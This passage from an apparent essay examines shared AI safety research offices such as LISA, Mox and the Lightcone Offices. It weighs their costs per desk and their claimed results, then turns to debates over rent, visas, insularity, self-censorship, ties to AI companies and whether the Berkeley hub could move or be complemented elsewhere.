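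By early 2025, LISA had five full-time staff and housed researchers affiliated with more than 50 outside organisations and universities. It became a registered charity that January and was looking for a new chief executive. Its trustees in 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, include Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. Such links help people in the two cities share experience, but they also mean that London is not a fully independent second attempt at a shared research hub.

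### What a desk costs

LISA's proposal set out three yearly budgets for an office with 120 places. The smallest, $1.22 million, covered LISA's staff and minimal office functions. The second, $2.28 million, added subsidised space for individual researchers and new organisations, and the largest, $3.74 million, also added ten research fellowships. The smaller two can be compared with Lightcone's yearly cost of about $1.4 million ($110,000 a month plus $75,000).

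Austin set up Mox in San Francisco because the existing offices were in Berkeley and he wanted to bring alignment researchers together with the city's technology scene and AI companies. A year after opening, Mox had 183 members and four floors, and was spending about $1.2 million a year.

| Office | Yearly cost | People or places counted | Cost for each | What the cost includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
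| Lightcone Offices | $1.4 million | About 100 people with regular access | $14,000 | Rent, food, contractors, staff time |
| LISA, basic budget | $1.22 million | 120 places | $10,000 | Staff wages, minimal office functions |
| LISA, core budget | $2.28 million | 120 places | $19,000 | The same, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations |
| Mox | $1.2 million | 183 members | $6,600 | Staff, building, amenities, events, improvements |
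| Mox | $1.2 million | 50 to 80 people on a typical day | $15,000 to $24,000 | The same |

The two rows for Mox show how much the cost per person depends on who is counted. Mox's managers say in *An incubator & community space in SF* that their costs per member compare favourably with those of other offices, and they are lower than LISA's budgeted costs. But many members are absent on any given day, and the other offices have not published daily attendance. LISA's figures are also per planned place, so if its office were half empty, the cost per person there would double. Lightcone's figure would have been about $11,000 without the excess rent.

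Mox earned about $100,000 a month against costs of $130,000, so donors had to cover roughly $2,000 per member per year. Austin wrote that Mox spent a lot of its time looking for ways to pay the bills, such as leasing offices to technology start-ups, and had neglected obvious things like social events with safety staff from the AI companies.

These costs are small compared with the cost of a researcher. LISA budgeted about $100,000 a year for each fellow. If a desk costs $14,000, a donor could fund seven researchers with desks or eight without them for nearly the same money. The office is the better choice if it makes each person's work at least 14 per cent more valuable, or 19 per cent at LISA's core budget. The required gain is actually somewhat lower, because people without a shared office still need somewhere to work and something to eat. A gain of that size is believable for a lonely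 independent researcher, but less so for someone who already works with a good team.

### The results they claim

None of these offices has published results for a comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether anyone who worked there made such a gain. LISA's proposal lists five papers with authors who worked mainly from its office, including *The Reversal Curse* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, both of which became well known. All five were online by early October 2023, within about five weeks of LISA's opening, so most of the work must have been done before it opened. Some of the authors may have benefited from a previous shared office in London, where MATS and ARENA had worked side by side, but the papers are better evidence of whom LISA attracted than of how it helped them.

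The job figures have a similar problem. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, over 80 per cent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Astra chooses people who want such jobs and look likely to get them, so many would probably have found one anyway. It would be better to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programmes must have many such applicants, since ARENA alone reported nearly 400 applicants for one round.

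Some of the testimonials are more useful than the totals because they describe particular events. At LISA, Leap Labs met its first full-time research hire in the office, a participant in one MATS cohort took a job with a member organisation, and several others began projects with residents they had not worked closely with before. These are the kind of new partnerships one would expect from the Harvard and Paris studies. But four of the five people who wrote the testimonials also sat on LISA's advisory board, and nobody asked for accounts from people who had left unimpressed.

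New organisations may be another sign that the offices had an effect. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two training programmes that came out of Constellation's Generator Residency, a three-month programme for people with general skills. One is for senior security professionals and the other is for technical people moving into policy. Both began within months of the residency's first summer, but founders with that much initiative might have started something elsewhere.

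The closest thing to a comparison comes from Lighthaven, where 41 writers paid to spend November 2025 publishing a post every day. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that their posts on LessWrong averaged 50 points from readers' votes, compared with 28 for everyone else's. But the writers were a selected group, so comparing their posts with their own earlier ones would have been more informative.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people whose work on global catastrophic risks it thought promising. When asked to pick the four influences that had mattered most, about 15 chose Lightcone's work other than LessWrong, a category that would have included the offices. About 40 chose LessWrong, not counting the writings of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. This suggests that the offices mattered less than LessWrong, but they had been open for under two years and served far fewer people. Eli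 Rose, who worked on Lightcone's grants at Open Philanthropy, doubted that the survey captured harm well, partly because people put off by the field were unlikely to be in it.

Very few users have tried to estimate what would have happened without an office. Joel Becker, a researcher who disclosed that he lives with two of Mox's managers, helped run a hackathon for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that it would not have taken place without Mox. He added that the hackathon had not been very helpful, which he blamed on the organisers and not on the building.

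## What researchers say about the costs of gathering in one place

The evidence about costs is skewed in the opposite direction from the offices' own records. It consists of forum arguments, one set of interviews and some journalism, and people with no strong feelings about Berkeley seldom write long posts about it. These sources can describe a cost and how it arises, but they can't show how many people it affects.

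### Getting to Berkeley

The longest debate about access began after the pandemic scattered the residents of Berkeley's shared houses. The LessWrong user mingyuan worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. In *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), mingyuan asked whether several hundred rationalists should use the chance to settle elsewhere. Dozens of readers replied, often to recommend the city they already lived in.

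Rent was a major complaint. An independent researcher who had just moved to Las Vegas reported getting an apartment 50% larger for roughly half the rent, or about a third as much per square foot. With the savings, the researcher didn't need to think about money within the next year and could do very different research. But cheap housing alone doesn't attract many people. Two AI safety researchers sharing a house in Reno, Nevada, offered a spare room for $400 a month, when a place in a Berkeley group house cost about $1,000. The room was still empty in September 2021, though they admitted they hadn't tried very hard to fill it.

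Visas are harder to weigh. Mingyuan counted them as a reason to stay in the United States, since most Berkeley rationalists were citizens and the rest already had visas. That reasoning leaves out everyone who never got one. Vaniver, who helped revive LessWrong, noted that only two of its six core team members were American. This might mean that foreigners can get in fairly easily, or that a hub in Oxford would have gathered even more of them. Family also gives people reasons to leave. One Berkeley couple was thinking of returning to the Midwest to be near relatives, and a contributor to a later EA Forum debate wanted a cheaper city, such as Philadelphia or Chicago, for people with children.

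When people move to a hub, the groups they leave can suffer. A former organiser of rationalist groups describes the danger in *Changes in Community Dynamics*, a follow-up to a 2018 critique. Local groups find newcomers and train organisers, and organisations in the hubs then hire those organisers. If this happens faster than the groups can replace them, the hubs eventually lose their supply of recruits. The organiser had nonetheless become less critical of Berkeley, because AI now seemed so urgent that rearranging the whole community would not be worth it.

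A reader in Philadelphia had once thought that some people should stay put to prevent this drain, but was becoming less sure. The few ambitious people there didn't seem to be doing much for everyone else. This was one tired person's impression, and the reader had also heard that many Bay Area projects were "kinda dumb".

### Whether a hub can move

In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), mingyuan explained why six weeks of debate had ended in a recommendation that the rationalist community stay in the Bay Area, even though mingyuan disliked living there and would have preferred to move everyone to Oxford. Mingyuan knew of about 38 group houses in Berkeley and San Francisco, with around five people in each, and assumed that half the community lived in such houses. That gives a community of roughly 400 people, all linked by friendships and jobs. MIRI was considering a move to rural New Hampshire,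 but when mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow it there.

Some feared that a move would break up one community without creating another. Habryka suspected that the wider rationalist community basically wouldn't exist without Berkeley. Mingyuan was less sure, because local groups might have grown stronger if Berkeley hadn't drawn people away.

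The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on mingyuan's first post, called the Bay Area "a terrible place to live in many ways" but thought it was by far the easiest place to recruit programmers and meet influential academics. He suggested that if people did want to leave, they could vote on a destination and sign a contract to move once enough others, perhaps 50, had signed. He said he was probably too attached to his own group house to take part. His reluctance shows why such a plan is difficult, because people may be willing to see the community move but have good reasons to stay.

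MIRI came closest to leaving Berkeley. After hundreds of hours of searching, it favoured Bellingham, a small city in Washington State, and Peekskill, a town just over an hour by train from New York. In June 2021 it dropped the plan, mainly because it had become unsure of its research strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on guesses about its future. Bellingham had also begun to seem isolated, and the area around Peekskill had a lot of Lyme disease. MIRI's decision is therefore weak evidence that Berkeley was irreplaceable.

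The argument against breaking up the Berkeley hub is good, but it doesn't show that the next organisation should open there. In the 2020 EA survey, 100 of 1,163 respondents lived in the Bay Area, more than in any other place but under 9 per cent. A later proposal on the EA Forum was only that people starting organisations or planning events consider the East Coast, which has more leading universities and is closer to the federal government. Critics replied that founders who went there would be farther from funders and other organisations. That is a real disadvantage, but it affects one project at a time and leaves the existing hub intact.

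### The fear of sounding stupid

In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley investigated what a friend had called the Bay Area's "corrupting forces". The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in alignment to some extent. The visitor asked people when they had found it hard to voice an opinion, then turned the experiences of around ten people into 23 short stories, with names borrowed largely from Shakespeare, choosing stories that seemed either typical or surprising. Almost any workplace would produce some answers to that question, so the stories illustrate self-censorship in Berkeley but don't show how common it is.

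A young researcher, "Hamlet", never asks a question that might sound stupid, because he came to find mentors and fears they would dismiss him. "Adrian" works out his ideas through free association and parables, then rewrites them with citations and explicit arguments so that LessWrong readers will take them seriously. "Cato" keeps half-formed ideas to himself because other people's first instinct is to tear them down. If many people hold back like this, neighbours in a shared office will hear mostly finished thoughts and lose much of the benefit of sitting together.

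Another story shows how closely the benefits and costs can be connected. "Valentine" happens to meet an established professional, who invites him to an after-hours office party he hadn't known about. There he talks to several leading alignment researchers and comes away with ideas that might help his work. Advocates of hubs hope for chance meetings like this, but the invitation depended on Valentine making a good first impression on the right person. He concludes that he should perhaps talk to such people more often.

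Months later, the visitor asked everyone whether they still agreed with their stories. They stood by 14 of the 23, three of them more strongly than before, but had become less sure of six and no longer endorsed three. People had weakened or withdrawn their support for five of the six stories about holding back in professional settings, compared with four of the other 17. Those six stories bear most directly on research, so this is mildly reassuring, although some people may have got used to keeping quiet.

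Hamlet himself gives a fair defence of the filtering. He thinks a place full of driven, talented people makes advanced conversations possible, and that any filter strong enough to keep it that way will exclude some people and intimidate others. Arriving in Berkeley felt like coming home to "Romeo", a graduate who had spent years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived. Someone who no longer has to defend the basic worry may find it easier to think about the details.

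Moving might not help much with status either. One person who preferred Boston said that the Bay Area had a clear hierarchy, with access to the top offices marking the elite, while Boston was more relaxed. But they expected a similar hierarchy to form in Boston once it had an important office of its own. Having several hubs may be more practical. A commenter on mingyuan's first post worried that a single hub could spread a dangerous idea or bad social norms through the whole field. Separate hubs would slow that spread, as sparse contact does in Zollman's model, but only if their members didn't all take their views from the same people.

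### Who is missing

An outside critic who shares MIRI's fears about AI has argued that being based in Berkeley cuts the field off from people it needs. The critic drew on public debate and a little personal experience, not on interviews. Much of the argument rests on MIRI's discussion of where to move, in which about 160 comments covered walks, taxis, mosquitoes and ticks. Almost nobody asked what kinds of people MIRI's staff would never meet if they chose a wealthy and politically uniform place.

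The critic's main example is classical liberals and conservatives who care about the rule of law. They already distrust unaccountable power, so they might listen to a warning that AI could become a new sovereign above voters, courts and markets. Some work in the courts and agencies that could act on it. But people in Berkeley seldom meet them socially, and the critic thinks treating them as equals there can lose a person friends, grants and status.

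The critic overstates the case against MIRI by describing its final choice as one between Berkeley and Bellingham. Peekskill was also a finalist, partly because of New York's mixture of cultures, and MIRI had considered how a place's culture would affect its thinking. But a Berkeley resident in the 2020 debate supports the critic's broader point, having found local politics so far to the left that they felt comfortable only with other rationalists. A city with uniform views can make a community that doesn't share them more insular.

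Berkeley's politics also protect people. Mingyuan pointed out that residents don't have to hide being transgender or having several partners, and was reluctant to take such a group to places where relatives had felt increasingly unsafe as Asian Americans. Moving to a more conservative area could therefore attract people with some outlooks and drive away people with others. One defender of Silicon Valley said that people there care very little whether someone went to Harvard or dropped out of high school. That may be true of how people treat each other, but high rents still keep some people out.

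Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar criticism of the research itself. The article quotes six named researchers and an anonymous former OpenAI employee, who are well informed but not a representative sample. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the network the article describes.

One of its examples is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to this work ignored mainstream academic venues and so reinvented existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had earlier asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

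Several people defended the insularity as efficient. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That is a good reason to avoid slow publication, but it does not justify having everyone live in the same city. Dispersal would not end the insularity either, because researchers could still read only LessWrong and apply to the same funders.

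### Friends at the AI companies

Many researchers who evaluate or criticise the AI companies have friends who work there. Transformer wrote that it would be difficult to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Its sources generally thought people handled the resulting tensions in good faith, but the article argued that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest.

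Two of the Berkeley stories show how such a friendship can affect what someone says. "Othello" suspects that the effect of a friend's work at an AI company could be anything from insignificant to the end of civilisation. He doesn't press the matter, because he isn't certain and the conversation would be unbearably awkward. "Taurus" has doubts about Anthropic's acceptance of computing power from Google, but he doesn't mention them to friends who work there, and he might also apply for a job at the company. The person behind Othello's story later felt even more strongly about it, while the person behind Taurus's became less worried, particularly about speaking to friends.

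Both men still had their doubts about the companies but had stopped sharing them. This is better than losing their judgement, but it still deprives their friends of criticism. A researcher who hears no objections may also wrongly conclude that nobody has any.

The argument for gathering in one place is that people who want to influence AI should live near those who are building it. The commenter who worried about a single hub still thought it extremely important to be close to "the nexus of power". In the later debate about the East Coast, a Californian called the case for keeping the main hub in the Bay Area "totally ironclad" for anyone who put AI risk first, despite being about to leave for Colorado because of the cost.

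Being nearby probably helps people learn what worries staff at the companies and which jobs are open. It doesn't give them access to unreleased models, which usually requires a job or a formal agreement. A former OpenAI employee described many policy, communications and legal staff checking research before publication. When companies publish less, conversation with employees becomes more valuable, but the employees also have more to keep confidential. A friend inside a company can be a way to influence its decisions, but only for someone willing to raise concerns with that friend directly.

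### What people have tried instead

In January 2023, Cavendish Labs announced a small research institute in rural Vermont for work on AI safety and pandemic prevention. Its founders wanted a cheap, quiet place where researchers would live and work on different floors of one building. They planned to visit Boston at least once a month and host a rotating group of visitors to avoid becoming too isolated. That year, Cavendish Labs offered fellows $1,500 a month plus food and housing, far less than LISA budgeted per fellow. The institute probably couldn't take anyone who needed a visa.

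A directory of AI safety organisations still listed Cavendish in March 2026, three years after its launch, which suggests that it has outlasted the Lightcone Offices. But if a rural institute is the only one of its kind for miles, anyone who leaves their job there may also have to give up their home and friends, which makes it harder to disagree with the people in charge. When MIRI was thinking of leaving, mingyuan foresaw this problem.

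Other new hubs have depended on a few people or a single patron. According to an update under *The Craft and the Community*, the founder of a planned rationalist hub in Manchester declared it doomed after housemates left without warning, owing about £3,000 in rent and bills. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* took a temporary gathering in the Bahamas as a sign that many people in EA would move for a good enough reason. FTX was based there until it collapsed. Oxford, mingyuan's first choice outside the United States, has since lost the Future of Humanity Institute. Organisers in Boston were more cautious, using *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* in March 2025 to test demand for an office before deciding whether to lease one.

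The argument for a hub in China is that it could reach people and institutions that Berkeley can't. A course facilitator who splits their time between London and Beijing has proposed a residential AI safety programme at a leading Chinese university. The facilitator argues that the United States and China dominate AI, so any system for checking how each country uses its computing power will need experts in both. Students from poorer countries might also find Chinese visas easier to get. Beijing already has some AI safety organisations, but the residential programme is only an idea, and its proposer doubts whether it is feasible or politically welcome. Students would eat, exercise, study and work together, which might relieve loneliness but would leave them few places to escape the group's opinions.

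Visits are easier to arrange than new hubs. Mox runs a guest programme for people working on AI safety and particularly wants visitors from Washington, London and other hubs. Most such programmes bring people to the established centres, but one proposal in the 2020 debate was for employees of Bay Area organisations to spend a couple of months living near a local group elsewhere. That would do more to help the groups that lose their organisers.

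The revival of LessWrong offers some support for remote work with occasional gatherings. Habryka thought he would probably never have started the project without knowing Vaniver socially, and *Location Discussion Takeaways* used this as evidence for living in one place. Vaniver replied that the groundwork had begun in Austin, helped by flights to reunions and winter celebrations. But Habryka committed only after Vaniver had moved to the Bay Area, and being in the same city made it easier to meet the other people involved. Vaniver wasn't sure whether video calls would have worked as well.
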